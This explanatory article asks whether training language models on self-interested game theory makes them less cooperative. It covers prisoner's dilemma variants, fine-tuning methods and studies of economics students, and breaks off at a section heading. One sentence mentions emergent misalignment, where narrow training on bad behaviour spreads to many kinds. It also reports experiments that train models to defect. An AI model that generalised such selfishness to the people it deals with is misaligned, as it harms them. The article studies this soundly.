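# Does training an AI on textbook self-interest make it less cooperative elsewhere?

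## The question, the games and the ways of training a model

Economists and game theorists often use the self-interest model, which assumes that each person chooses whatever gives that person the highest payoff. This assumption is useful for explaining some behavior. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) gives the example that more people form car pools when energy prices rise. The assumption also appears throughout the textbooks, lecture notes and worked exercises used to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers also deliberately train a language model to play selfishly, either by showing it the answers a purely selfish player would give or by rewarding it for the points it wins. The question is whether this narrow training also makes the model less cooperative in situations unlike those used in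 training. Here, "spread" means such a change.

People have argued for four decades about whether studying economics makes students selfish or whether selfish students are more likely to choose it. A similar question about language models has become practical because companies now use them as agents that negotiate, set prices and deal with other agents.

The answer is not obvious. A student can correctly describe selfish play in an exam and still split a taxi fare fairly afterwards. A language model can likewise learn to describe selfish play without playing selfishly when nobody has asked for a description. But practice can also have lasting effects. Frank and colleagues thought it would be remarkable if years of exposure to a theory that predicts defection had no effect on what economists expect of others. In language models, researchers have documented emergent misalignment, in which training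 on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour of many kinds.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

Most of the evidence comes from economic games, small situations with fixed rules in which an experimenter can watch how much one player gives up for another. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment, each without knowing the other's choice. To cooperate is to choose the action that serves the pair; to defect is to choose the one that serves oneself at the other's cost. With a common set of payoffs the game looks like this, the first number in each cell being yours:

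| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gets you more either way, and the other player faces the same payoffs, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the same argument holds for any payoffs ranked in this order, from highest to lowest: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, cooperating alone. The game is one example of a social dilemma, which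 is any situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

Several other games recur in the research.

- **The repeated prisoner's dilemma.** The same two players meet again and again, and each remembers what the other did. A player can repay cooperation or punish defection, so the game measures reciprocity and foresight along with generosity.
- **The public goods game.** Suppose four players hold 10 points each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common fund and divides it equally among them. Each point brings its giver back only half a point, yet if all four give everything they finish with 20 each. Contributions measure a willingness to bear costs for a group, mixed with a guess about what the others will do.
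- **The dictator game.** One player divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. Since the recipient cannot reward or punish the giver, a gift here is about the cleanest sign of concern for another's outcome that any of these games offers.
- **The ultimatum game.** One player proposes a division and the other accepts it or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept a penny, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science students offer about 40% and responders usually reject offers below 30%. A rejection measures what someone will pay to refuse unfair treatment; a generous offer may reflect fairness or only fear of rejection.
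- **The trust game.** A trustor decides how much money to send to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it on the way, and the trustee decides how much to return. Sending depends largely on what the trustor expects back. Returning measures reciprocity, because the trustee has nothing further to gain, and in experiments between 20% and 50% of trustees return nothing.

In game theory, a payoff is a number that represents how much a player prefers an outcome, whatever the reason, rather than an amount of money. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Games*, stress that a player who gives up money to help someone else can therefore be perfectly rational. The self-interest model adds the assumption that only one's own money or points count. This leaves out social preferences, which are how much a person or a language model weighs other people's outcomes, fairness or reciprocity against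 its own money or points. Teaching a model to reason well about games is therefore separate, at least in principle, from teaching it to be selfish, though a textbook exercise usually teaches both at once.

### When a selfish player cooperates

Even a player with no social preferences will sometimes cooperate. For example, suppose the player faces ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Always defecting scores 14 points, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, while always cooperating scores 3 per round, or 30.

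A known last round complicates this. Defecting in round ten, when no punishment can follow, raises a player's total from 30 to 32. But if both players expect this, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, then in round eight, and so on back to the first round. When the players do not know which round is last, and another round is likely enough, this reasoning cannot start, and steady cooperation is a best reply to tit for tat. People seem not to follow the backward reasoning very far even when they know the number of rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that behaviour in long games of known length differs little from behaviour in games of uncertain length until the final few rounds.

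Taking turns can have a similar effect. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In one of their examples mutual cooperation pays 81 each, mutual defection pays 38 each, and a lone defector gets 90 while the lone cooperator gets 34. A selfish second mover always defects, since 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. The selfish first mover has to consider who the opponent might be. Lu and colleagues supplied beliefs taken from human play: 28% of second movers answer cooperation with cooperation, and 11% cooperate even after a defection. Then

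- cooperating is worth 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16;
- defecting is worth 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72.

The selfish first mover cooperates. If the 11% figure stayed fixed, it would still cooperate as long as it expected at least 21% of second movers to reciprocate. It would defect if it were certain that the second mover was also selfish.

Lu and colleagues built many of their "selfish" examples from payoffs like these, so a model trained on sound selfish reasoning saw many cases where the correct answer was to cooperate. Counting defections alone is therefore a poor way to measure selfishness. A single simultaneous game measures it much more clearly than a repeated or sequential one, because in the single game the selfish choice is the same whatever the player expects others to do.

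### Two ways of fine-tuning a language model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers first adjust the weights by training the model on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific set of data or tasks. Telling a model to play selfishly changes only the text it receives, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects can persist when no such instruction is given.

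In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies questions with finished answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. A program measures the probability the model assigns to each successive piece of an answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable, then repeats this for the whole set. Lu and colleagues used only 400 examples for each kind of player. Each example held a short instruction (for the selfish player, to maximise expected payoff), a description of a game, and a worked solution like the arithmetic above, ending in a choice. The model never played the games for points during this training, but had both the reasoning and the choice to copy.

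In reinforcement learning, the model tries something without being given an answer to copy, the trainer's program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, had models play whole games several times from the same starting conditions and compared the score at each point in a game with the average of the other attempts. Suppose four attempts at a one-round game score 5, 3, 1 and 1. The attempt that scored 5 is above the average of the other three, about 1.7, so training makes the model more likely to repeat that choice. Each attempt that scored 1 is below the average of the other three, which is 3, so the model becomes less likely to repeat its choice.

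This procedure can train a model to act selfishly without mentioning selfishness, depending on how the program scores its choices. Piche and colleagues found that models moved towards defection when each was rewarded only for its own points. The same algorithm can reward the two players' combined points instead.

Training by imitation and training by reward could affect a model's behaviour elsewhere in different ways. A model that imitates economics answers might learn little more than how to write them when a question looks like coursework. Reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded choice, which could be a habit specific to one game or something broader. The method alone doesn't determine how far the effects spread, so the experiments have to test behaviour in situations very different from the training material.

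### Values, beliefs and the reading of the task

If a player that used to cooperate now defects, at least three things could have changed: its values (the weight it gives to anything besides its own points), its beliefs about what others will do, or its interpretation of the task.

Whether a player cooperates depends on its beliefs about the other player as well as its values. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player might like mutual cooperation for its own sake, enough to add a bonus of 3 and make it worth 6. If the other player has a chance *p* of cooperating, then cooperating is worth 6*p*, since it brings 6 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Defecting is worth 5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when 6*p* > 4*p* + 1, which means *p* is above 1/2.

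| Bonus | Chance the other cooperates | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | Cooperate |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | Defect |

In the middle row, the player is more pessimistic about others than in the top row, but no less kind. In the bottom row, it has the same opinion of others as in the top row but cares less about cooperating. An observer who sees only the player's choices cannot tell which of these changes has occurred.

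With no bonus, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting 4*p* + 1, so defecting is better at every value of *p*. Beliefs about what the other player will do matter in a single simultaneous prisoner's dilemma only to someone who already has social preferences. For that player, a bonus above 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator and defecting is the best reply to a defector, so the best choice depends on how much the player trusts the other to cooperate.

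The third possibility is that a student who sees a prisoner's dilemma on paper may treat it as an exam question with a right answer, and write "defect" because that is the Nash equilibrium. This could happen without any change in the bonus or *p*. Language models are at least as susceptible, because their training data includes many textbooks that present the game, and the expected answer there is nearly always "defect".

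Frank and colleagues collected evidence on all three. To hold beliefs fixed, they asked students what they would do if they knew for certain that their partner would cooperate. Of 31 students in an advanced public finance course, 58% said they would defect, compared with 34% of 41 students outside economics. This gap looks like a difference in values. On beliefs, economics students were 42% more likely than others to predict that a partner would defect. When students explained how they had played for real money, 31% of economics students referred only to features of the game, compared with 17% of the others. The others more often mentioned their partners or human nature.

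The 58% figure is harder to interpret than it seems, though, because the question was hypothetical and the economics students who answered it were recruited through an economics course. Some may well have treated it as coursework, and fixing their beliefs doesn't rule that out.

Experiments on language models have used similar checks. Lu and colleagues asked the model to predict the other player's move as well as choose its own. This helps, but the prediction is also just text the model produces, and may not be what drives its choice. Piche and colleagues removed the name "prisoner's dilemma" from their instructions and relabelled the moves A and B, to make it harder for the model to rely on memory of the textbook game. A sharper test would present the same conflict of interest without a payoff table, for example as flatmates deciding who cleans the kitchen. If the model chooses selfishly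 only when there is a payoff table, it is more likely that training changed how it reads the task. If it still does so when its partner is certain to cooperate and the setting looks nothing like a game, a change in its values is the better guess.

### Selection and training effects

Finding a change doesn't show that the training caused it. A selection effect is a difference that existed before the training, because certain people chose to take it. A training effect is a difference that the training causes. In the literature on students, it is usually called indoctrination. If economics students defect more than historians, the cause could be either effect or both.

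Comparing the two groups once cannot settle the question, however large the samples. Measuring the same people before and after a course is better, because the first measurement captures the differences they arrived with. This still requires a comparison group, since students also change over a term for other reasons. Frank and colleagues surveyed introductory economics classes in September and December and used an astronomy class for comparison. But the students had chosen their own courses, and those who chose economics might have changed differently anyway. Random assignment addresses this problem because the groups then differ beforehand only by chance. However, experimenters can usually assign only brief exposure to economics, such as an hour's reading, rather than a full degree.

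Language models avoid part of this difficulty because they don't choose their training. A researcher can also make exact copies of a model, train them differently and compare the results, which is impossible with students. This advantage is lost when a study compares models from different companies. Those models differ in size, data and much else, so a difference in their behaviour is little evidence about the effect of any one part of their training, just as a difference between economists and historians is little evidence about the effect of studying economics.

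Comparing a fine-tuned model with its own untouched original is better but still not enough, because fine-tuning on almost anything can change a model's existing behavior. A study also needs a matched control, which is a model or group that had the same training except for the one feature under study. Lu and colleagues came close to this. They trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on selfish solutions and another on solutions by a "moral" player, who gives half the weight to its own expected payoff and half to what it would get if everyone acted the same way. Both copies were trained on the same number of examples, in the same format, about the same kind of game. Piche and colleagues' control was a model trained by the same algorithm but rewarded for both players' points.

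When one copy of a model is trained on selfishness and the control copy on morality or teamwork, a difference in how cooperative they are may mean that the first became less cooperative, that the second became more so, or both. To tell which, a researcher also needs to measure the original model's behaviour, and ideally that of another copy fine-tuned on equally long, equally mathematical material that has nothing to do with anyone's interests.

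## Economists compared with other people

The simplest way to look for an effect of economics is to give economists and other people the same task once and compare the results. Researchers have done this since 1981, and economists have usually cooperated less. Etzioni (2015), in *The Moral Effects of Economic Teaching*, reviewed dozens of studies on economics and selfishness and found only a few with the opposite result. It is much harder to establish why the groups differ.

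*Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981) reports twelve versions of a public goods game, run by post and telephone. In the basic version, Marwell and Ames gave 225 tokens to each of 32 high school students in Madison, Wisconsin, and told them that they belonged to a group of 80. A student earned one cent for each token kept. Each token put into the common fund earned about 2.2 cents, split equally among all 80 members, so the giver got back about 0.03 cents. Each student would earn $2.25 if everyone kept all their tokens and $4.95 if everyone gave them all. On average, the students gave 42% of their tokens.

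Marwell and Ames then varied the group size, the stakes and what people knew about each other's choices. People still usually gave between 40% and 60%, and Frank and colleagues put the average over the first eleven versions at about 49%. For the twelfth version, Marwell and Ames recruited 32 first-semester graduate students in economics at the University of Wisconsin, who gave 20%.

The economists also talked about fairness differently, and may have thought about it differently. More than three quarters of the other participants said that a fair person would give about half or more. Over a third of the economists refused to answer or gave replies too complicated to classify. The economists as a group were also about half as likely as the other participants to say that fairness had concerned them.

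Marwell and Ames's result started this literature, but their economists differed from the other groups in more than their field. The economists were older than the high school students and undergraduates in the other versions. The basic group had 16 boys and 16 girls, whereas economics graduate classes were mostly male, as Frank and colleagues point out, and Marwell and Ames did not report the sex of their economists. The economists' tokens were also worth twice as much. That probably matters little, since high school students playing for doubled stakes contributed 47%, although contributions fell to around 30% when the stakes were five times as high. Gerlach (2017), in *The games economists play*, mentions a later failed attempt to replicate the finding.

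Marwell and Ames thought that either selection or training might explain the gap. Graduate teaching can hardly explain it, because these students had barely begun it and only two could identify the theory behind the experiment. The gap might come from economics they had studied earlier, or from the sort of person who goes on to graduate study in the subject.

### Bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma

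Carter and Irons (1991), in *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?*, compared 43 economics majors with 49 other students in a one-off ultimatum game over $10. When proposing a division, the economics majors kept $6.15 on average and the others kept $5.44. When responding, the economics majors would accept as little as $1.70, while the others wanted at least $2.44. The economics majors were closer to the self-interest model in both roles, but neither group was close to it, since the model predicts an offer of one cent.

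Accepting a low offer is weaker evidence of selfishness than making one, because both players end up with more money than if the offer were rejected. The offers are also imperfect evidence, because Carter and Irons gave the proposer's role to students who had scored higher in a word game. Economics majors learn that pay reflects what a worker contributes, so they may have been more likely than other students to think they had earned a larger share.

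According to Stand-Up Economist's *Are economists selfish?*, an online literature review, Carter and Irons found that economics students were already different when they began the subject, and concluded that economists are "born, not made".

Frank and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%, over 267 games. If both players cooperated, each earned $2, and if both defected, each earned $1. If only one defected, the defector earned $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Students met and talked in groups of three, then went to separate rooms and chose privately whether to cooperate with each of the other two. The researchers added a random amount to every payment so that nobody could work out what the others had done.

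The gap between economics majors and other students was much smaller when the students could first promise each other to cooperate, though nobody could enforce the promises or check whether anyone had kept them. With promises, economics majors defected 28.6% of the time and the others 25.9%. Without promises, the rates were 71.8% and 47.3%. A player who cared only about money would have defected despite promising to cooperate, so most of the economics majors did not play as the self-interest model predicts after making a promise.

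With other factors held constant, men were about 24 percentage points more likely to defect than women, so a group with more men will look less cooperative whatever its members study. After adjusting for sex, year of study and the version of the game, Frank and colleagues estimated that economics majors were 17 points more likely to defect. This estimate leaves out 60 students who cooperated with one partner and defected against the other. Its standard error is about 8 points, so the data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from roughly 2 to 32 points.

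The argument that training plays a part comes from comparing younger and older students in the games without promises.

| Defection rate | First and second year | Third and fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Economics majors | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Other students | 53.7% | 40.2% |

Older students outside economics were more cooperative than younger ones, while economics majors hardly differed by year. Frank and colleagues took this as a sign that studying economics holds back a change that most students go through. Their claim is that economics majors would have become less selfish had they studied something else. The figures don't show the majors becoming more selfish over time.

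The evidence for this is weak. In the longer version of their paper, Frank and colleagues report a regression on 124 students in which defection falls by about 3 points between the younger and older economics majors and by 16 points among the others. The difference between these changes is about 14 points, but the standard error on the economics majors' change alone is 16 points, so chance could easily have produced the whole pattern. One would also expect the 20-point gap among first- and second-year students if economics attracted less cooperative people to begin with.

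### Charity, lost letters and membership dues

Frank and colleagues also sent a questionnaire about charitable giving to 1,245 professors in 23 disciplines and received 576 usable replies. Only 75 economists replied, and seven of them (9.3%) said they gave nothing to any charity, compared with between 1.1% and 4.2% in the six other groups of disciplines.

Economists' other answers in the same survey were fairly ordinary. They gave 91% as much to charity as professors in other fields with similar incomes, although the researchers estimated those incomes from years of experience and salaries at one private university. Economists also reported volunteering slightly more hours than average and voting almost as often as everyone else.

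Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, raised the possibility that economists are just more open about behaviour that other people hide. To avoid relying on what people say, they left stamped, addressed, unsealed envelopes in 64 classrooms at George Washington University shortly before advanced classes met. Each envelope held ten $1 bills and a note saying that the money repaid a loan. Half the classes were in economics and half in other subjects, mainly psychology, political science and history.

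Students returned 18 of the 32 letters left for economics classes to find (56%) and 10 of the 32 left for other classes (31%). Someone from a non-economics class also mailed back an empty envelope.

A difference of eight letters at one university, statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, is too little to support Yezer and colleagues' conclusion that economics students are substantially more cooperative in the real world than other students. The researchers also didn't know who had picked up each envelope, so the experiment cannot account for age or sex, as Frey and Meier (2003) object in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* Some finders may not have been in the intended class, since a letter that nobody noticed would still have been there for the next one, though this would tend to shrink the difference. Yezer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate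 selection from training, and pass on a reader's suggestion that advanced economics courses may attract unusually studious, well-behaved students.

Their doubts about surveys have better support. When they asked students in introductory courses about a lost envelope containing $100, students on average gave themselves a 68% chance of returning it and a stranger a 25% chance. Economics students and others gave similar figures for themselves. The actual return rate for the $10 letters was 44%. The sums and the students differed, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that people's predictions about their own honesty are too flattering to be good evidence of how they behave.

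In their reply, *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) accepted that the field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous. They argued instead that economics encourages students to think people are mainly self-interested, that people who think so expect others to defect, and that people who expect defection nearly always defect themselves. They thought this put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who denied that economics training inhibits cooperation.

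Their own earlier survey supports the last step of that argument. In it, 30 of 31 economics students and 36 of 41 others said they would defect if they knew their partner would. But the argument also requires that training cause economists' pessimism about other people, and a comparison between economists and others can't show that. The argument also doesn't apply to the lost letters, because a person who finds an envelope has no partner who might defect. Pessimism could make economists worse partners in a shared project without making them less honest with a stranger's ten dollars.

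Laband and Beil (1999), in *Are Economists More Selfish Than Other 'Social' Scientists?*, studied working academics instead of students. The American professional associations for economics, political science and sociology based their dues on income and relied on members to report it truthfully. To detect cheating, Laband and Beil surveyed members about their incomes and compared the answers with the brackets in which members paid. For example, Beil and Laband reported in *The American Political Science Association Dues Structure* that nearly a quarter of political scientists paid at the lowest rate, but only 2% of those surveyed reported an income that low.

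erasmuse (2004), in *Are Economists Selfish?*, a blog post on the 1999 paper, gives its main figures. The economists' association lost 7% of its dues to underpayment, the political scientists' 9% and the sociologists' 22%. Among members earning over $50,000, however, 33% of economists underpaid, compared with 26% of political scientists and 50% of sociologists. Economists therefore did better than sociologists on both measures, but only on one of them did they do better than political scientists. Frey and Meier add that Laband and Beil themselves thought the differences insignificant after allowing for how much each group could save by cheating. The dues are still useful evidence against the idea that a career in economics makes people conspicuously dishonest about money.

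### What economists expect of other people

Gerlach tested whether economics students care less about fairness, have a different idea of what is fair, or expect less of other people. The experiment involved 165 students at a British university: 42 in economics, 60 in arts subjects and 63 in sciences. Each took all three roles in an unfamiliar game. A proposer divided £12 with a receiver. A judge then either accepted the division and earned £7, or paid £2 to overrule it and divide the £12 differently. The judge could never gain money by overruling, so a purely selfish judge would accept any division.

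| | Economics | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | £2.83 | £4.75 | £4.79 |
| Offer expected from others | £2.88 | £4.21 | £3.98 |
| Offer considered fair | £5.06 | £5.27 | £5.32 |
| Share of judges overruling an offer they thought unfair | 16% | 48% | 60% |

The economics students had nearly the same idea of a fair offer as everyone else, but they expected others to offer less and offered less themselves. Gerlach estimated that their lower expectations accounted for about 53% of the gap in offers. This estimate depends on expectations having shaped offers, not the reverse. Gerlach asked about expectations first, but a student could have decided on a low offer while reading the rules and then assumed that others would do the same.

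Low expectations of others are a poor explanation for how the judges behaved. A judge had already seen the offer and could correct it for £2, whatever anyone else might do. Gerlach argues that people who expect others to break a norm feel less obliged to enforce it. It is at least as plausible that the economics students were less willing to spend £2 on a stranger, which would be a difference in values. The evidence that they cared as much about fairness as other students did is also weak. When explaining their offers, 48% of economics students mentioned fairness, compared with 67% of arts students and 59% of science students. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 42 economics students, the study could easily have missed a real one.

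Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2021), in *Economics Students*, tried to separate selection from training by splitting both economics or business students and other students by year of study. They surveyed 600 students in classrooms at the University of Granada in 2010, of whom 204 studied economics or business. Students rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7. The compassion statement was that the student was not worried about how much money they had, but about there being people with less. The envy statement replaced "less" with "more". The third statement was that if unemployment benefits rise, fewer people will be willing to work.

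First-year economics and business students scored lower on compassion than other students, and the same gap appeared among students in later years. The two groups did not differ in envy. First-year students in both groups responded similarly to a statement about unemployment benefits, but among students in later years, those in economics and business agreed with it much more often. Espín and colleagues concluded that economics students' preferences differ because of self-selection, while their beliefs are "indoctrinated".

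This account is plausible and would reconcile much of the earlier work, but the survey can't establish it. Espín and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so the first-year and later-year students were different people. Only about 59 of the economics and business students were in their first year, so it is hard to rule out a modest effect of training on compassion. The result on beliefs comes from one question, with a *p*-value of 0.04, and part of it reflects lower agreement among older students in other subjects.

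The question about benefits is also a poor measure of whether someone thinks people are selfish. Introductory economics courses, including Granada's, teach that higher benefits reduce employment, so agreement may only show that students remembered the lesson. Someone could also agree because they expect a few people to stop looking for work, while thinking nearly everyone is decent. Similarly, a student who is short of money may disagree with the compassion question without being indifferent to the poor.

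### Why one comparison cannot show a training effect

Differences between students in earlier and later years can come from who leaves the subject as well as from training. Suppose 100 students begin economics, 60 of whom would defect in a prisoner's dilemma and 40 of whom would cooperate. If 20 of the cooperators switch to another subject, 60 of the remaining 80 will defect. The defection rate rises from 60% to 75% without anyone changing their behaviour. Gerlach makes the same point.

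A gap between new economics students and other new students shows that some difference came before the course, as Carter and Irons argued, but it doesn't rule out an added effect from the course. Studies could also miss a training effect if the more selfish students left economics for better-paid subjects.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as sex. If 80% of economics students and 50% of other students were men, the 24-point difference between men and women in the 1993 experiment would by itself produce a gap of about 7 points in defection, which is a sizeable part of the observed gap but not most of it. Gerlach's economics students still gave less after an adjustment for sex. Adjusting for ambition, family background or interest in money would require measuring them too.

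Familiarity with the games is harder to adjust for because it comes with an economics education. Frank and colleagues recruited many of their students from courses that taught the prisoner's dilemma. Frey and Meier worry that economists treat such an experiment as "an IQ test of sorts", a phrase they take from Frank. In an unfamiliar game like Gerlach's, students can't recall the answer, but they can still work it out using the method they learned in class.

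The choice of comparison group also matters. *Are Economists Rational, or Just Different?*, which used bargaining and prisoner's dilemma games with American and Canadian students, reported signs that psychology students were less selfish than both economics students and students from other disciplines. Where that is true, a study that compares economists only with psychologists will exaggerate how selfish economists are relative to people in general.

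Etzioni's review leaves out many of these difficulties, though it covers both sides, including Yezer and colleagues and several studies that found no effect, and Etzioni accepts that selection plays a part. But Etzioni applies the word "debased" to a mix of conduct and opinions that don't all belong together. The examples include taking bribes and being less inclined to call it unfair when a shop raises the price of bottled water on a hot day, an opinion a person may hold because they think higher prices bring in more water. Another example is a survey by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. According to *Large Effects of Small Cues*, it asked people to imagine being vice president of a firm with falling profits and to decide how many workers to lay off. Economics students laid off more, but they may have been answering as they thought a vice president should.

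Etzioni's argument that a single course can make people less moral relies heavily on the before-and-after honesty survey from 1993. Etzioni calls the survey's differences significant, although Yezer and colleagues had pointed out that the original paper reported no significance tests for them. Etzioni also weights the two economics classes equally when averaging them, although one had 48 students and the other 115.

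## People observed before and after economics training

To separate a training effect from the differences that students brought with them, researchers can measure the same people before and after a course and see how much other people changed over the same months. Economists call this method difference in differences. Suppose economics and history students each divide £10 with a stranger in September and again in December, and these are their average gifts:

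| | September | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | £3.00 | £2.60 | −£0.40 |
| History | £4.00 | £3.80 | −£0.20 |

In December the economics students gave £1.20 less than the history students, but they had already given £1.00 less in September. The history students' gifts fell by 20p without any economics training, perhaps because students have less money by December. The economics students' gifts fell by 40p, so the estimated effect of the course is the additional fall of 20p.

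This estimate is right only if the economics students would also have given 20p less without the course. Statisticians call this assumption parallel trends. The groups may start at different levels, but only the course may change the gap between them. The estimate would be wrong if banks sent recruiters to the economics students in November, or if the least generous history students skipped the December session. Researchers can't check the assumption directly, because they never see how the economics students would have behaved without the course. Several earlier measurements would show whether the gap was already changing, but a survey that spans a single term has only one measurement from before the course.

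### An honesty survey in three classes

Frank and colleagues used this design in 1993 to argue for a training effect. In the first and last weeks of the autumn term, they gave a questionnaire to two introductory microeconomics classes at Cornell University, with 48 and 115 students, and to 30 students in an introductory astronomy class.

The questionnaire described two situations. In one, a computer company ships ten computers to a small business but bills it for only nine; in the other, someone loses an envelope containing $100, with the owner's name and address on it. For each, students estimated how likely another person was to do the honest thing, and then how likely they were to do it themselves. Two of the four questions therefore measured students' beliefs about other people rather than their own stated honesty.

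The teacher of the smaller economics class researched game theory and industrial organisation, and emphasised the prisoner's dilemma and other cases in which the need to survive works against cooperation. The teacher of the larger class specialised in the economic development of Maoist China and spent less time on such material, though the class used a mainstream textbook. Frank and colleagues expected a bigger change in the game theorist's class.

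They matched each student's two questionnaires and recorded whether each answer had become more honest, less honest or neither. Answers became less honest most often in the game theorist's class, less often in the other economics class and least often in astronomy. A longer version of the paper instead reports a shift towards cynicism in the game theorist's class, none in the other economics class and a weak shift the other way in astronomy. The two accounts are compatible if many students in the other, larger economics class became more honest while others became less so. In that case, the evidence for a training effect comes only from 48 students with one teacher.

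Those numbers are small. If about 30% of students in a class normally gave a less honest answer the second time, the game theorist's class would have to differ from the astronomy class by about 21 percentage points for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level. Recording only the direction of change also counts a small change in a student's answer the same as a large one.

Frank and colleagues wrote that the two economics classes gave virtually the same answers in September. But Yezer and colleagues, who obtained the unpublished averages, reported that the game theorist's class was considerably more cooperative at the start. If a class scores unusually high partly by chance, it will tend to score closer to average the next time, whatever it is taught. Yezer and colleagues thought this might explain most of the change.

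They also repeated the survey at George Washington University in autumn 1993, with two economics classes, a biology class and a psychology class of roughly 130 to 175 students each. The changes in the average answers, in percentage points, were:

| Chance that... | First economics class | Second economics class | Biology | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the owner reports the billing error | −1.3 | −7.1 | −3.1 | +4.6 |
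| you report it | −2.9 | −4.0 | −3.1 | +5.7 |
| a stranger returns your $100 | +4.3 | +1.6 | +0.7 | −2.1 |
| you return a stranger's $100 | −0.7 | −5.8 | −1.9 | −2.4 |

Across the four questions, the economics classes fell by an average of 2.0 points and the biology and psychology classes by 0.2, so the difference in differences is about −1.8 points. It would be about −0.1 with only biology as the comparison and about −3.4 with only psychology. The direction matches the Cornell survey, but the size depends almost entirely on which class is the control.

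None of the changes within a class was significant at the 5% level, not even the 7-point fall in the second economics class, so the survey could easily have missed an effect of several points. Yezer and colleagues kept the forms anonymous because they feared that students would be less willing to admit to selfishness if they could be identified. This lost some precision, since they couldn't match each student's two answers.

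Students also chose between a decade in which the American economy grew by 7% a year and Japan's by 15%, and one in which America grew by 5% and Japan by 4%. The second leaves both countries poorer but America growing faster than Japan. At the start of term 61% preferred it, and by the end 56% did. The share fell in the biology and psychology classes as well as in economics, so without a control group, an economics teacher might have credited the course. Yezer and colleagues suspected that the shift came from publicity around that autumn's vote in Congress on the North American Free Trade Agreement.

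### Donations at the University of Zurich

Frey and Meier studied decisions that students had to make anyway, rather than answers to a questionnaire. Each semester, the University of Zurich asked every student who renewed their registration to tick one box if they wanted to give 7 francs (about $4.20) to a fund that made cheap loans to needy students, and another if they wanted to give 5 francs (about $3) to a fund for foreign students. The data covered 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters, from winter 1998/99 to winter 2000/01.

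Economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students. Before the first lecture, 68.0% of new economics students gave, compared with 72.8% of other new students, which is good evidence that part of the gap is a selection effect.

Economics students' probability of giving fell by 6.9 percentage points relative to other students' when they entered the main stage of their degree, after about two years. This apparent training effect can be explained by a change in who was in the group. Many students had failed the exam required to enter the main stage, and most of the remaining economics students were in business economics, which an American university would call business administration. Frey and Meier could trace some of the remaining students back to their first two years, when the future business students were already less generous, with 61%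 giving compared with 73% of those who later chose economics proper.

To remove such differences, Frey and Meier compared each student with themselves in other semesters. This comparison excludes students who always gave or never gave, leaving 7,129 who changed their decision at least once. Each extra semester of economics lowered a student's odds of giving (the chance of giving divided by the chance of not giving) by about 2% relative to other students' odds. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from 8% lower to 4% higher.

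For a wavering student who would otherwise give 68% of the time, the estimate and interval translate as follows:

| Economics studied | Estimated chance of giving | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four semesters | 66% | 61% to 71% |
| Eight semesters | 64% | 53% to 74% |

The null result therefore doesn't rule out a fall of 7 points over two years, or even 15 over a full degree, if the effect builds up evenly. The average effect on all students would be smaller, since three quarters of them never changed their decision during the study.

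Frey and Meier argued that a training effect should be greatest among doctoral students, who have absorbed the most economics, but their data provide almost no information about this group. For the same wavering student, the interval for the chance of giving after starting an economics doctorate runs from 47% to 93%. The result for students entering the main stage of economics proper is more informative, though the group is fairly small. These students' giving rose relative to that of other students, and the interval excludes a relative fall of more than about 4 points.

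Students who had specialised in economics at high school were 3.9 points less likely to give. Frey and Meier note that this could be selection or training. If it was training, some of the effect had happened before their data began.

The donations reflect students' opinions of the funds as well as their generosity. In a separate survey of 2,321 Zurich students, economics students were more critical of the funds and further to the right politically. Students in the survey who doubted that the funds were necessary or effective gave less often. A course could change such opinions without making anyone care less about poor students.

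### Majors and non-majors at the University of Washington

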